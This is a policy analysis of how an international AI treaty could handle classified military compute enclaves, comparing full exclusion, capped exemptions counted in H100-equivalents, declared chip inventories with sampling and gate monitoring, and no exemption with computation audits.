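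Hendrycks and colleagues also want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, not to replace them, so that no state has to rely on espionage alone when deciding whether to attack. An agreement that excluded enclaves would give up some of the access the threat is meant to secure.

Milder penalties suit the exclusion better. A state that detected a restricted run could impose sanctions, leave the agreement or start a similar run of its own. These threats are more credible because they are less dangerous to carry out, but they are also weaker, and a state that started its own run would abandon the restraint the agreement was meant to secure. Under a wide exclusion, even sanctions would be hard to justify, since the run would have been legal.

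### When a partial agreement is better than none

The main objection to the exclusion is that states would use it for the runs that the agreement restricts. In the earlier payoff example, a state did best by moving its run to an uncapped enclave. Its civilian data centers could still pass every inspection, which might reassure the other parties when they ought to be worried.

Supporters can reply that a partial agreement is better than none, because it would still restrain companies and give governments information they now lack about civilian training abroad. This argument is reasonable only if the alternative is no agreement. Governments sometimes accept inspections they once refused, as the superpowers did in 1987 after negotiators limited what inspectors could see at missile factories. If a similar compromise is possible for classified computers, a full exclusion concedes too much.

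The reply also depends on how many runs would move. Suppose the agreement stops every restricted run in civilian data centers, but some of them reappear in enclaves. A secret run may be more dangerous than an open one, because fewer people can check its safety and rivals get no warning. If it is four times as dangerous, the agreement reduces the total danger only if fewer than a quarter of the runs move; if it is twice as dangerous, the limit is half. Nobody knows how much more dangerous secret runs are, but an agreement that merely drove frontier training into enclaves could be worse than no agreement.

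The case for an exclusion also depends on the agreement's purpose, because a state gains more from a secret training run under a ban than under a mild agreement. Daley's advance-warning arrangement makes sense when neither side expects a small lead to become permanent, and leaving classified compute unmonitored may then be tolerable. A government that thinks a single secret run might bring lasting dominance has little reason to let its rival exclude classified compute.

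Finally, the parties would need some control over what enters the enclaves. Under the Iran deal, inspectors could stay away from certain military bases partly because they were watching the plants that could produce nuclear material. The equivalent for AI would be tracking the chip supply, even if nobody checked how the military used the chips. Without a limit on the number of chips in the enclaves, though, tracking would only show how fast the enclaves were growing.

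## The case for a capacity cap on exempt enclaves

Under a capacity cap, a state could keep inspectors out of its enclaves as long as the enclaves together held too few chips to complete a restricted run. The other parties would not have to know what the chips were computing, because no use of them could exceed the training limit. They would still have to know how many chips there were, which is itself difficult to establish.

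Plans for monitoring civilian chips already use the same principle of exempting small-scale computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest that verifiers set aside data centers that can't do a large training run and focus on the rest. Baker and colleagues limit their six layers of checking to uses of thousands of chips over several months. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) treats the amount of hardware to regulate as a political choice. Exempting weaker chips leaves a good deal of AI work ungoverned, at least at first, but makes an agreement much easier to implement.

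Nobody appears to have published a figure for how much military compute an agreement could safely exempt. The closest is in MIRI's draft, which limits each cluster outside monitored facilities to 16 H100-equivalents. That limit doesn't apply to a state's total, and the draft would give military sites lighter checks instead of exempting them. Wasil and colleagues mention that an agreement might include a maximum capacity for each data center. The caps below are therefore illustrative arithmetic, not anyone's proposal.

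### How large a cap could be

The largest safe cap follows from the training limit:

Maximum chips = FLOP threshold ÷ (operations per second per chip × utilisation × run time in seconds)

An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.25 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. Dividing the threshold by that number gives the cap.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Cap if a run lasts one year | Cap if a run lasts two years |
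|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 8 | 4 |
| 10^24 | 80 | 40 |
| 10^25 | 800 | 400 |
| 10^26 | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| 5 × 10^26 | 40,000 | 20,000 |

These numbers are probably somewhat generous. An H100 runs about twice as fast in a less precise, 8-bit number format. Scher and colleagues assume that format and 50% utilisation when they estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. On their assumptions, the one-year cap for 10^24 FLOP falls from 80 chips to 32.

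The run time is harder to choose, because a state can always train for longer. But if training methods keep improving, a very long run produces a weaker model than a shorter one that starts later with better methods. If methods improve threefold a year and a run cannot adopt new ones partway through, the best run on a fixed stock of chips lasts about eleven months, so one year is a reasonable assumption. If an agreement also stops research into better methods, as MIRI's draft tries to do, a state loses nothing by starting early, and negotiators should assume a run of several years.

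Under MIRI's ban of 10^24 FLOP, the cap would be 80 chips, which would fill ten ordinary servers. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would occupy 13 chips, and the whole national allowance could hold six copies. That might support an assistant for one agency, but it would probably not be enough for armed forces that want AI to search reconnaissance images, plan supplies and defend networks. Scher and colleagues also point out that some military data centers may exceed 16 H100-equivalents for non-AI work, and a cap would have to count those chips too. At such a strict threshold, a capped exemption is hardly different from no exemption.

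A threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest known training runs of late 2025, gives a cap of 40,000 chips. A ministry could do a lot of classified work with that many. It could also secretly train a model almost as large as the biggest of that time without breaking the agreement. Even this cap would be restrictive, because the reported $9 billion package for US intelligence agencies could buy up to 288,000 H100s, about seven times as many chips as the cap allows.

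A cap is therefore most practical when the agreement restricts only very large runs. Any disagreement about where to set the agreement's threshold also affects the cap. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), experts and members of the public were divided on what role training-compute thresholds should play and how to set them.

### Why a safe cap shrinks

As training methods improve, a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP will produce a more capable model, though completing it in a year will still take the same number of chips. If methods improve threefold a year, a run of about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP next year will produce roughly the model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. To keep the same level of ability out of enclaves, the parties would have to lower the threshold and, with it, the cap, which would fall from 40,000 chips to about 13,300 after one year and 4,400 after two.

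The threefold rate is a historical average that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024. Scher and colleagues still used it in late 2025, and concluded that the size of the clusters that need monitoring would also fall by a factor of three each year. To show how much depends on this rate, the table also includes slower and faster rates, which are not published estimates.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Cap today | After one year | After two years |
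|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Threefold | 40,000 | 13,300 | 4,400 |
| Fivefold | 40,000 | 8,000 | 1,600 |
| Tenfold | 40,000 | 4,000 | 400 |

Progress can also jump suddenly, which an average doesn't show. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Another jump of that size would reduce the safe cap from 40,000 to about 5,600. If a state made the discovery inside an enclave, the other parties would not know that the cap had become too high.

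*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) recommends that any threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. MIRI's draft has one, which would let the head of the agreement's technical body change a threshold immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and the United States and China could each veto that approval. Lowering an enclave cap would force a ministry to give up working chips, so the state with the most to lose would have a reason to block the change.

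Negotiators could avoid repeated votes by writing a schedule of reductions into the treaty, or by setting the initial cap low enough to remain safe for several years. At a threefold yearly gain, a cap meant to last five years would have to be 243 times lower, or about 165 chips instead of 40,000. Few defence ministries would accept that in exchange for keeping their computers closed.

The cap would not have to fall so quickly if the parties had the more modest aim of preventing an enclave from overtaking monitored civilian AI. Scher and Thiergart observe that developers with the most compute may keep the most capable models, because they also benefit from better methods. The parties could therefore compare the enclave's size with that of the largest civilian clusters, and a fixed cap would become safer as those clusters grew. This would help under an agreement that slows AI development, but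 not under MIRI's ban, which would stop civilian training from growing.

### What to count

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists operations per second, memory and the connections between devices as possible measures of compute. A treaty would need a unit, based on measures like these, that two governments could both use even if they distrusted each other.

The simplest cap would count chips, but it would ignore upgrades. Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that one GB200, a newer Nvidia product, performs about as well as 2.5 H100s. A state that replaced 40,000 H100s with 40,000 GB200s would stay within its cap while its capacity rose to 100,000 H100-equivalents. That is enough for a one-year training run of about 1.25 × 10^27 FLOP, two and a half times the threshold used to set the cap.

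Counting in H100-equivalents adjusts for differences in chip speed. MIRI's draft also multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so that a chip does not appear more powerful just because it can work faster at lower precision. The unit still doesn't account for differences in memory or in how quickly chips exchange data, both of which matter when thousands of chips train one model. The draft partly addresses this by requiring monitoring for any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s, even if its chips are slow.

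A cap could also be set in megawatts. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 40,000 of them draw 28 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. Outsiders may be able to estimate a site's power supply without entering it, which is a considerable advantage when the site is secret. But newer chips perform more operations per watt, so a fixed power cap would allow more computation every year. Power readings are also a weak check on computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute*, measured Nvidia A100 chips and found that, in the worst case, a power record alone could not rule out hidden computation equal to 1.16 times the machine's declared capacity.

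A cap on total yearly FLOP comes closest to what the agreement restricts. It would let a ministry keep spare chips for a war and leave them idle in peacetime. But it would not separate training from inference, so a ministry with a generous allowance for running models could use it to train them instead.

A yearly FLOP limit would also require someone to measure the FLOP used inside the enclave. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes secure hardware with which a state could prove how much computation went into a model, or that no model above a threshold had been trained on a particular set of devices. If a state accepted such hardware in its enclaves, the parties could check the training limit directly and would hardly need a capacity cap. Without the hardware, outsiders could not check whether the state was keeping to the yearly limit.

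H100-equivalents with an added memory limit therefore seem to be the best available unit. Power use could serve as a rough cross-check, since an enclave that draws several times the power its declared chips could use would at least raise questions.

### One cap for all enclaves

A cap on each enclave would be easy to evade, because a state could build more enclaves. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each, which could together carry out a run that needs 100,000. Splitting the work might make it 30% more expensive, but they think a government determined to cheat could easily afford that. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centers over its own fast network. Newer methods reduce the need for such a network, because each site can work alone for longer before sharing its results.

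Limits on smaller units have the same weakness. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) warns that a developer could evade a FLOP limit on individual chips by splitting one large run into many small ones. Under MIRI's draft, five clusters of 16 H100s would together have 80 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year. The draft therefore prohibits owners from networking small clusters into a larger one.

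The cap must instead cover all the exempt chips a state holds, whether they belong to the army, an intelligence agency, a weapons laboratory or a contractor. A government office would have to divide the allowance among them. This could be awkward at home, since agencies that hide programs from one another would have to tell that office how many chips each program uses. But the government would at least have a way to notice when an agency was gradually moving into restricted training.

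A cautious negotiator would also lower the cap to allow for chips that might be at hidden sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that outsiders could find most unconcealed facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but could not rule out a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 if a state tried to hide it. With a threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, subtracting 10,000 hidden chips leaves 30,000 for the enclaves, and subtracting 100,000 leaves none. With a threshold of 10^26, even 10,000 hidden chips would exceed the full allowance of 8,000.

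A cap still has some value, because a state with 10,000 hidden chips can do less with 8,000 exempt chips than with 288,000. But the parties could no longer say that a restricted run was impossible, only that it would require a hidden site as well as an enclave, which would make detection more likely.

Countries could also get around a national cap by pooling chips with their allies. Suppose the United States and five allies each had a cap of 8,000 chips. Together they could hold 48,000, enough for a training run six times the 10^26 FLOP threshold. China would probably want a single cap for the whole alliance. The allies could object that they are separate states with their own armies, and that some of them would never lend their computers to Washington.

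Negotiators would also have to decide whether a chip counts toward the cap of the state that owns it, the state where it is located or the state that uses it. A government could get around an ownership rule by renting chips from an ally, or a location rule by putting its own chips abroad. Counting by use makes the most sense in principle, but outsiders may not know who is using a classified computer. The safest rule would count a shared chip against every state that can use it, but this would discourage allies from sharing chips even for harmless purposes.

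Commercial data centers abroad can raise the same dispute. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes Iranian drone strikes in March that damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the one in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. If the claim were true, negotiators would have to decide whether any of the capacity at a commercial site in Bahrain counted toward the American cap.

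A cap calculated for isolated enclaves is also too high if those enclaves can draw on work done by monitored compute.

### Growing demand, unequal rivals and existing models

Armed forces have legitimate reasons to want more classified inference. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes partnerships between defence contractors and AI companies to build military applications on frontier models. It also describes a US command-and-control strategy that depends on AI to organise and analyse incoming information ever faster. A cap that shrinks every year would conflict with this demand.

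Better methods would relieve some of the pressure, because they can also reduce the compute needed for inference. If inference became three times more efficient in a year, 13,300 chips could then do the work that takes 40,000 today. Whether this would be enough depends on how quickly demand grows, and agencies tend to find new uses for a model when it takes less compute to run. A ministry could also move its less sensitive work to monitored data centers and reserve the exempt chips for its most secret files.

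Special hardware might allow a larger cap. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text that users send and receive, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips exchange when training a model together. Inspectors would not have to see any code, but they would need physical access to confirm that nobody had added faster cables, and the exemption exists to keep inspectors out.

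Chips that can run models but not train them would avoid some of this difficulty, since inspectors could examine them before they entered the enclave. Scher and Thiergart estimate that such chips would take at least two years to develop and test. They also expect that a highly competent state could get around the restriction, for example by running the missing operations on other chips.

The highest safe cap is the same for every country because it depends on the training threshold, and a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP takes the same number of chips anywhere. Another objection to equal caps is that a country with bases around the world may want more classified compute than one whose forces stay mostly at home. The parties can lower the cap for the state with smaller needs, but they cannot safely raise it for the other.

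A cap set as an absolute number of chips would be better than one set as a percentage of each state's chips, though a percentage might look fairer. One per cent of a national stock of 10 million H100-equivalents is 100,000, well above the loosest cap in the table. Scher and colleagues likewise argue that the danger from chips that escape monitoring depends on their absolute number, not only on their share of the total. If one side needs more compute, offering it more monitored compute would be safer than enlarging its exemption.

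The hardest problem for a cap is that a state can improve a model without a large training run. Developers often do this through post-training, or further training of an existing model. As of mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, and many of them were free to download. A ministry could copy one into an enclave and adapt it to military work with far less computation than it took to create.

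MIRI's draft sets a separate ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new models. The cap would have to be about eight chips, or one server, to enforce that ban. No cap could enforce the draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, because even one H100 passes it in less than ten months.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that checking only aggregate figures, such as a model's total training FLOP, is unlikely to be sufficient. A cap is an even cruder check, since it limits only how many FLOP an enclave could perform. It can prevent a state from secretly training a very large model from scratch. But any cap large enough for a rival's army to accept would give little protection to a government that is more worried about what that army could do with an existing model.

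## Declared chip inventories for each enclave

A cap on exempt chips works only if the other parties can tell whether a state is keeping to it. Each state would have to declare the chips in its enclaves, and the others would need to check the declaration without learning much else about the sites. It is fairly easy to confirm that the declared chips exist, but much harder to confirm that there are no others.

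### What a state would declare

MIRI's draft agreement includes a template, written for facilities that inspectors would also monitor. As Scher and colleagues describe it, each state would submit a register within 120 days and update it at least every 90 days. The register would give the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where available, and the connections between them. An enclave could use the same entries plus a record of changes, as in this invented example:

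| Entry | Example for one enclave | What the other parties can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Site | A named building | Send inspectors to the right place |
| Chip type | H100 | Convert the number into H100-equivalents |
| Number | 6,000 | Add it to the state's total and compare the total with the cap |
| Serial identity | A list of 6,000 serial numbers | Choose individual chips to inspect, and look for duplicates |
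| Arrivals | 400 since the last declaration | Compare with the supplier's sales records |
| Removals | 150, to a monitored data center | Check that the data center received them |
| Failures | 7, in storage | Keep counting them until someone witnesses their destruction |

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains why this much detail is useful even if the state lies. If Russia reports how many missiles it keeps at each base, inspectors can disprove the report by visiting one base, whereas disproving a national total would require visiting many. A detailed lie is also harder to keep consistent. Syria told nuclear inspectors that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid.

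New START, the 2010 treaty on US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, relied on similar declarations. Twice a year, the two governments exchanged data on the missiles and bombers at each base, and each weapon had a unique identifier that inspectors could check. The United States repeatedly certified that Russia was complying. Then the pandemic stopped the inspections, and Russia suspended its participation after invading Ukraine. The treaty allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, whereas a single enclave might hold several thousand chips, each small enough to carry in a rucksack.

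### One chip from factory to destruction

If an army orders an Nvidia chip for an enclave, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processor, another plant attaches the memory, and a server builder installs the finished chip in a machine with seven others. Under MIRI's draft, monitoring begins at the factory and continues until the chip reaches a declared site, so the chip's record starts before the army owns it.

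The sale may be the weakest point in the record. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how customers buy from Nvidia, from server builders such as Dell, or through distributors that supply many small resellers around the world. Any of these companies could forge a document or lose track of a chip.

The army would announce the delivery at least 14 days ahead so that observers could watch it. Baker suggests monitoring chips in transit with cameras and GPS devices, and having each site keep a chip for a minimum period before shipping it on. Otherwise, a manager could explain a missing chip by claiming it had just been shipped. Once observers at the enclave had matched the chip's serial number to the announcement, the chip would count toward the cap.

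The chip may eventually fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips at a US supercomputing center, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, an enclave with 40,000 chips would replace about 180 a year. If its operator reported several thousand failures in a year, the other parties might suspect that working chips were being reported as broken and moved elsewhere. MIRI's draft removes most of the incentive to do this by counting broken chips as working ones until officials certify their destruction. It also forbids owners to salvage or resell parts without permission.

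An agency will probably want its own staff to destroy any chip that has processed secrets. Observers still need to see that the staff are destroying the right chip and not a replica. The two sides could meet in a room at the edge of the site, where the observers read the serial number and watch the staff shred the chip. Baker also mentions the option of storing old chips until they are obsolete.

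Serial numbers are easy to fake. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replicas, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to replace servers that had already gone to China. A government could probably run such a scheme better. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest treating the serial number as a first check, then switching the chip on and having it prove its identity with its built-in secret cryptographic key.

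### The national balance

A complete history of every declared chip still leaves out the chips that a state never declared. The other parties could estimate how many there are from a national balance:

Unaccounted chips = made at home + imported − exported − destroyed − monitored − declared in enclaves

Suppose a country has made or imported 10.6 million H100-equivalents, exported 100,000 and destroyed 500,000, so that 10 million should remain. Inspectors find 9.91 million in monitored data centers, and the state declares 40,000 in its enclaves. That leaves 50,000 unaccounted for.

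Those 50,000 chips could be at a hidden site, or they might not exist, since a 0.5% error in the estimate of 10 million would account for all of them. About 40,000 chips could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, so the balance would have to be accurate to within 0.4% to rule out such a run. The margin would shrink to 0.08% with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and to 80 chips in 10 million under MIRI's ban. The balance would need to be even more accurate than this, because a state could use its undeclared chips together with those in its enclaves.

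The small clusters that MIRI's draft leaves unmonitored would add to the remainder. Holding 40,000 chips would take 2,500 clusters of 16 chips each, and the national balance would not show whether anyone had illegally combined them.

Chips made before the agreement would probably cause the largest errors, because nobody was monitoring them when they left the factory. Scher and colleagues would reconstruct the existing stock from several years of sales records and compare it with what owners report. This would work poorly for chips smuggled into China, which Scher and colleagues estimate at 100,000 to 1 million H100s. Epoch AI's range is even wider, and both ranges are many times wider than a cap of 40,000. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on preventing chip trafficking, cites a report that about $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At 2025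 prices, that would buy about 32,000 H100s, nearly as many as the cap allows.

An agreement might lead some owners to declare these chips, since they would have less to fear from doing so, and MIRI's draft suggests that governments could pay people to move their chips into monitored facilities. Uncounted chips would also matter less as they wore out, as long as the parties monitored new production. But the balance would be least reliable in the agreement's first years, when the parties have the least reason to trust each other.

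China's own factories are a more lasting problem. Customs records and Nvidia's sales figures don't cover chips that a Chinese company makes and sells to the Chinese army. Scher and colleagues note that China's emerging supply chain already produces some notable AI chips. Baker suggests putting instruments on chip-making machines, tracking purchases of manufacturing materials and posting monitors at factory gates. MIRI's draft would halt AI chip production wherever such monitoring was not feasible. China would find such a halt hard to accept while it cannot rely on American chips. China would also doubt the American balance, which would depend heavily on records from US companies and TSMC in Taiwan.

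### Tracking chips by location

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centers. Inspectors could start immediately by counting chips and installing cameras. A newer method uses the chips themselves to help prove their location.

To verify a chip's location, a trusted server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so a round trip of ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost less than $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Developers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, and Nvidia is working on its own. But the method fails if a state steals a chip's key or takes over one of the trusted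 servers, and it cannot locate a chip that is switched off in a shipping crate.

Location checks are of little use inside an enclave, because a chip on an isolated classified network cannot respond to a foreign server, and its owners wouldn't want it to. The checks could still improve the accounting for civilian chips. If nearly all the monitored chips responded regularly, inspectors could concentrate on those that stopped responding. A register should list each of those as broken, in transit or delivered to an enclave.

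The United States may soon require some form of tracking for chips sold abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act 42 to 0 in March, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). The committee's version requires neither location tracking nor a remote off switch, and the Commerce Department could choose on-site inventories instead. The chip industry's US association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported in early December that congressional leaders had agreed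 to attach the bill to the annual defense legislation, which Congress had not yet passed.

The bill could help the US government find a diverted chip in Malaysia, but it would not give the Chinese government any information about chips delivered to the Pentagon. An international agreement would need a similar rule that covers chips in each party's own territory.

### What a random sample can find

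Inspectors can pick serial numbers at random from the declared list and ask to see those chips, rather than examine every one. If a fraction f of the entries is false, the chance that n random checks all miss the false ones is about (1 − f)^n. With 1% of entries false and 300 checks, that chance is about 5%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry.

| False entries in the list | Checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
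|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.4% | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the list. About 300 are enough to find a fault affecting 1% of the chips, whether the list has 40,000 chips or 10 million. Whether a fault of that size matters depends on the training limit. In an enclave with 40,000 chips, 1% is 400 chips, which could perform about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year. That is a hundredth of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP threshold but five times the threshold for MIRI's ban.

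Sampling is probably more valuable in civilian data centers than in enclaves, because a chip missing from an enclave already counts toward the cap. A cheating state would gain more by secretly moving chips from monitored data centers into an enclave and leaving dummies behind. If it took 40,000 of the 9.91 million chips in the earlier example, about 0.4% of the civilian entries would be false. About 750 random checks across the country would have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy, if inspectors could recognise it.

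Avellar and Grunewald suggest a cheap way to do such checks for exported chips. The US government would name a chip at random, and its owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to send it to a nearby American embassy or consulate. This might also work for an enclave, because inspectors could stay outside while the staff brought the chip to the gate. The deadline would have to be too short for the state to fetch the chip from another site.

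All these checks must come as a surprise. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill's option for on-site audits requires only "periodic" ones. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound, because a predictable visit gives the owner time to rearrange the evidence.

A false entry may also be an honest mistake. If clerks get one serial number in a thousand wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 26% chance of containing at least one error. The parties should agree beforehand how many errors justify a larger sample, to reduce the risk that a typing mistake causes a diplomatic incident.

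### Chips in another room

Inspectors draw the sample from the state's own list, so they can't pick a chip that the state left off it. They could check 300 chips in an enclave, find every one in order, and not know that the state had left another 40,000 off the list. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, had this problem in Iraq. Its inspections concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons program that nearly succeeded.

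One remedy is to watch the entrances. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union could monitor the gates of designated missile plants for thirteen years. Baker describes teams of 30 who lived nearby and checked that anything large enough to contain a banned missile left only through a few designated exits. They measured or weighed outgoing objects and sometimes X-rayed them, but did not enter the plant.

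Monitors at an enclave would mostly watch what came in. Chips are far easier to conceal than missiles, but a state would need a great many of them. 40,000 chips would fill 5,000 ordinary eight-chip servers, and workers carrying in ten loose chips a day would need about eleven years to bring in that many. Gate monitoring is therefore a fairly good defense against a large undeclared cluster, but only if the parties know what was inside when the monitoring began.

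Inspectors would have to check the building against its floor plan to find that out. The IAEA does this at nuclear sites during and after construction, and sometimes uses equipment that can detect altered rooms or underground spaces. A new enclave would be easiest to check while still empty. At an existing one, staff could switch off screens and cover documents before inspectors walked through, since inspectors would need to see only the rooms and hardware. Baker also wants inspectors at the exits during such a visit, so nobody can move chips out of a room before the inspectors reach it.

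A limit on the electricity supply would make undeclared chips less useful. If the supply could support only the declared chips and their cooling, running extra ones would mean switching others off. Any spare capacity would weaken the limit, though, because 7 megawatts could power another 10,000 H100s.

Gate monitoring and a single inspection of the floor plan would probably give the most assurance for the secrecy lost, because foreigners could stay outside after that inspection. But the state would still have to let inspectors into the building once. If it refused, the other parties would have little evidence beyond the national balance, which is too imprecise to enforce most of the useful caps.

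### Keeping the inventory secret

An inventory of each enclave's chips would be useful to a rival's military planners. They could infer from the number of chips which sites matter most, and so which to attack first. A sudden series of deliveries could reveal preparations for war, and frequent failures might show that the chips were running unusually hard.

States have accepted similar risks before. Nearly all disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The 1991 START I treaty, which limited long-range weapons, included a classified agreement on exchanging coordinates and site diagrams. Governments could likewise keep enclave inventories from the public, but the rival would still receive them.

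A state could reveal less by declaring a range for each site, such as 1,000 to 5,000 chips. But ten such sites could hold anywhere from 10,000 to 50,000 chips, a range too wide for enforcing a cap of 40,000, so the state would also have to declare its exact national total. Even then, inspectors who counted 4,000 chips at one site could confirm only that the count was within the declared range, and they would lose most of the advantage of a detailed declaration.

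Sealed digital commitments could preserve that advantage. For each site, the state would combine its inventory with a long random number, run both through a hash function, which turns any data into a short code, and give the other parties only the code. Nobody can practically work back from the code to the inventory, or find a different inventory that produces the same code. The random number prevents a rival from running guesses at the inventory through the same function until one matches. If another party challenged the site, the state would hand over the inventory and the random number. Inspectors would check that these produced the original code and then count the chips.

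A commitment prevents a state from changing its declaration after it learns which site the inspectors have chosen. The declaration could still be false, and ordinary hash codes cannot show whether the sites' combined total is under the cap. Cryptographers have designed other commitments that the parties could add up while they were still sealed, so the state would reveal only the total. The state would also have to prove that none of the sealed numbers was negative. Otherwise, it could offset 20,000 real chips by declaring an imaginary site with minus 20,000.

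A trusted third party could do the same job more simply. It would hold the full inventories, compare them with sales records, look for serial numbers that appeared twice, and tell the other parties only whether each state was under its cap. The IAEA's role is partly similar, since states report their nuclear material to it. But an office that held every major power's military chip inventory would be an obvious target for spies, and the United States and China might never agree on who should staff it.

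Sealed site inventories, an open national total and a yearly quota of challenges therefore seem the better choice for rivals. Each challenge would still reveal something. If a state had 20 enclaves and its rival challenged three different ones each year, the rival would have seen them all within seven years. The state could move its chips afterwards, but under rules like MIRI's it would have to announce every transfer.

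## The case for no exemption

The strictest view is that classified chips should have no exemption from monitoring, because even a tightly capped one would let a ministry secretly adapt a powerful existing model. Someone has to check what the chips compute, preferably without learning the secrets they process.

Removing the exemption also makes a refusal more informative. In the earlier example, a refusal barely raised an observer's suspicion, because 95% of innocent ministries would also refuse. If the treaty obliges ministries to accept checks, innocent ones have a reason to cooperate. If only 20% of innocent ministries would still refuse, a refusal would raise the observer's suspicion from 10% to about 36%. Baker and colleagues note that the parties could presume a violation when someone refuses to cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation.

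### Designing for secret users from the start

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Ben Harack of the University of Oxford and colleagues, starts from deliberately pessimistic assumptions. It assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that future treaties might have to govern even very sensitive uses in detail. It also assumes that developers will be able to spread training across many small data centers with little loss, and that algorithms may improve quickly. A scheme that works under these conditions should also work under easier ones, but a scheme built for commercial clusters may not work under harder ones, since it may depend on access that no army would grant.

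Harack and colleagues judge that nobody could verify rules on data center computation today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. They expect verification of AI-enabled weapons to remain limited even then. A rule of no exemption would therefore be more practical if it covered enclaves and left out the chips inside drones and missiles. Leaving those chips out would matter little for training limits, because the handful of chips in a drone can't carry out a large training run.

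Under the proposed scheme for data centers, engineers would install special-purpose verification hardware wherever the rules apply. The parties would also build a separate data center, which each side had inspected and trusted, to analyze evidence without revealing its contents. An intelligence agency would then have to trust a machine its own experts had inspected, rather than trust a foreign official.

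Harack and colleagues also advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites when possible. If an agency runs its AI cluster in its headquarters, inspectors may pass offices and communications rooms on the way. They would see much less in a separate building that holds only AI chips. Separation reduces the conflict between access and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, but can't remove it because the chips themselves process secrets. A separate building is also easier for an enemy to identify and bomb, so an army might resist the move for reasons unrelated to cheating.

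### Accounting for the computation

Baker and colleagues describe a way to check a cluster's work, similar to a financial audit. The state declares which models, data and code its chips used, preferably in a form that keeps them confidential. An auditor picks some of the declared work and repeats it on a small, physically secured cluster to see whether the results match. Sensors estimate how much the whole site computed. If the declared jobs add up to less than that total, the chips have also done undeclared work.

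An enclave with 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak speed for ninety days would perform about 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the verified jobs came to 2.8 × 10^25, the missing 3 × 10^24 would be three times MIRI's threshold for a forbidden run. But a 5% error in the sensors could hide about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, so the method suits a high threshold much better than a low one. The state could also run its declared jobs efficiently, claim that they were slow, and use the time it saved for undeclared training. To catch this, the auditor must know how fast each job could have run, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

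The auditor also needs records that the state can't rewrite after learning which ones will be checked. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping every wire that carries information between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would seal this traffic with hashes, just as a state could seal its chip inventory, and an auditor could later ask to see the data behind any hash.

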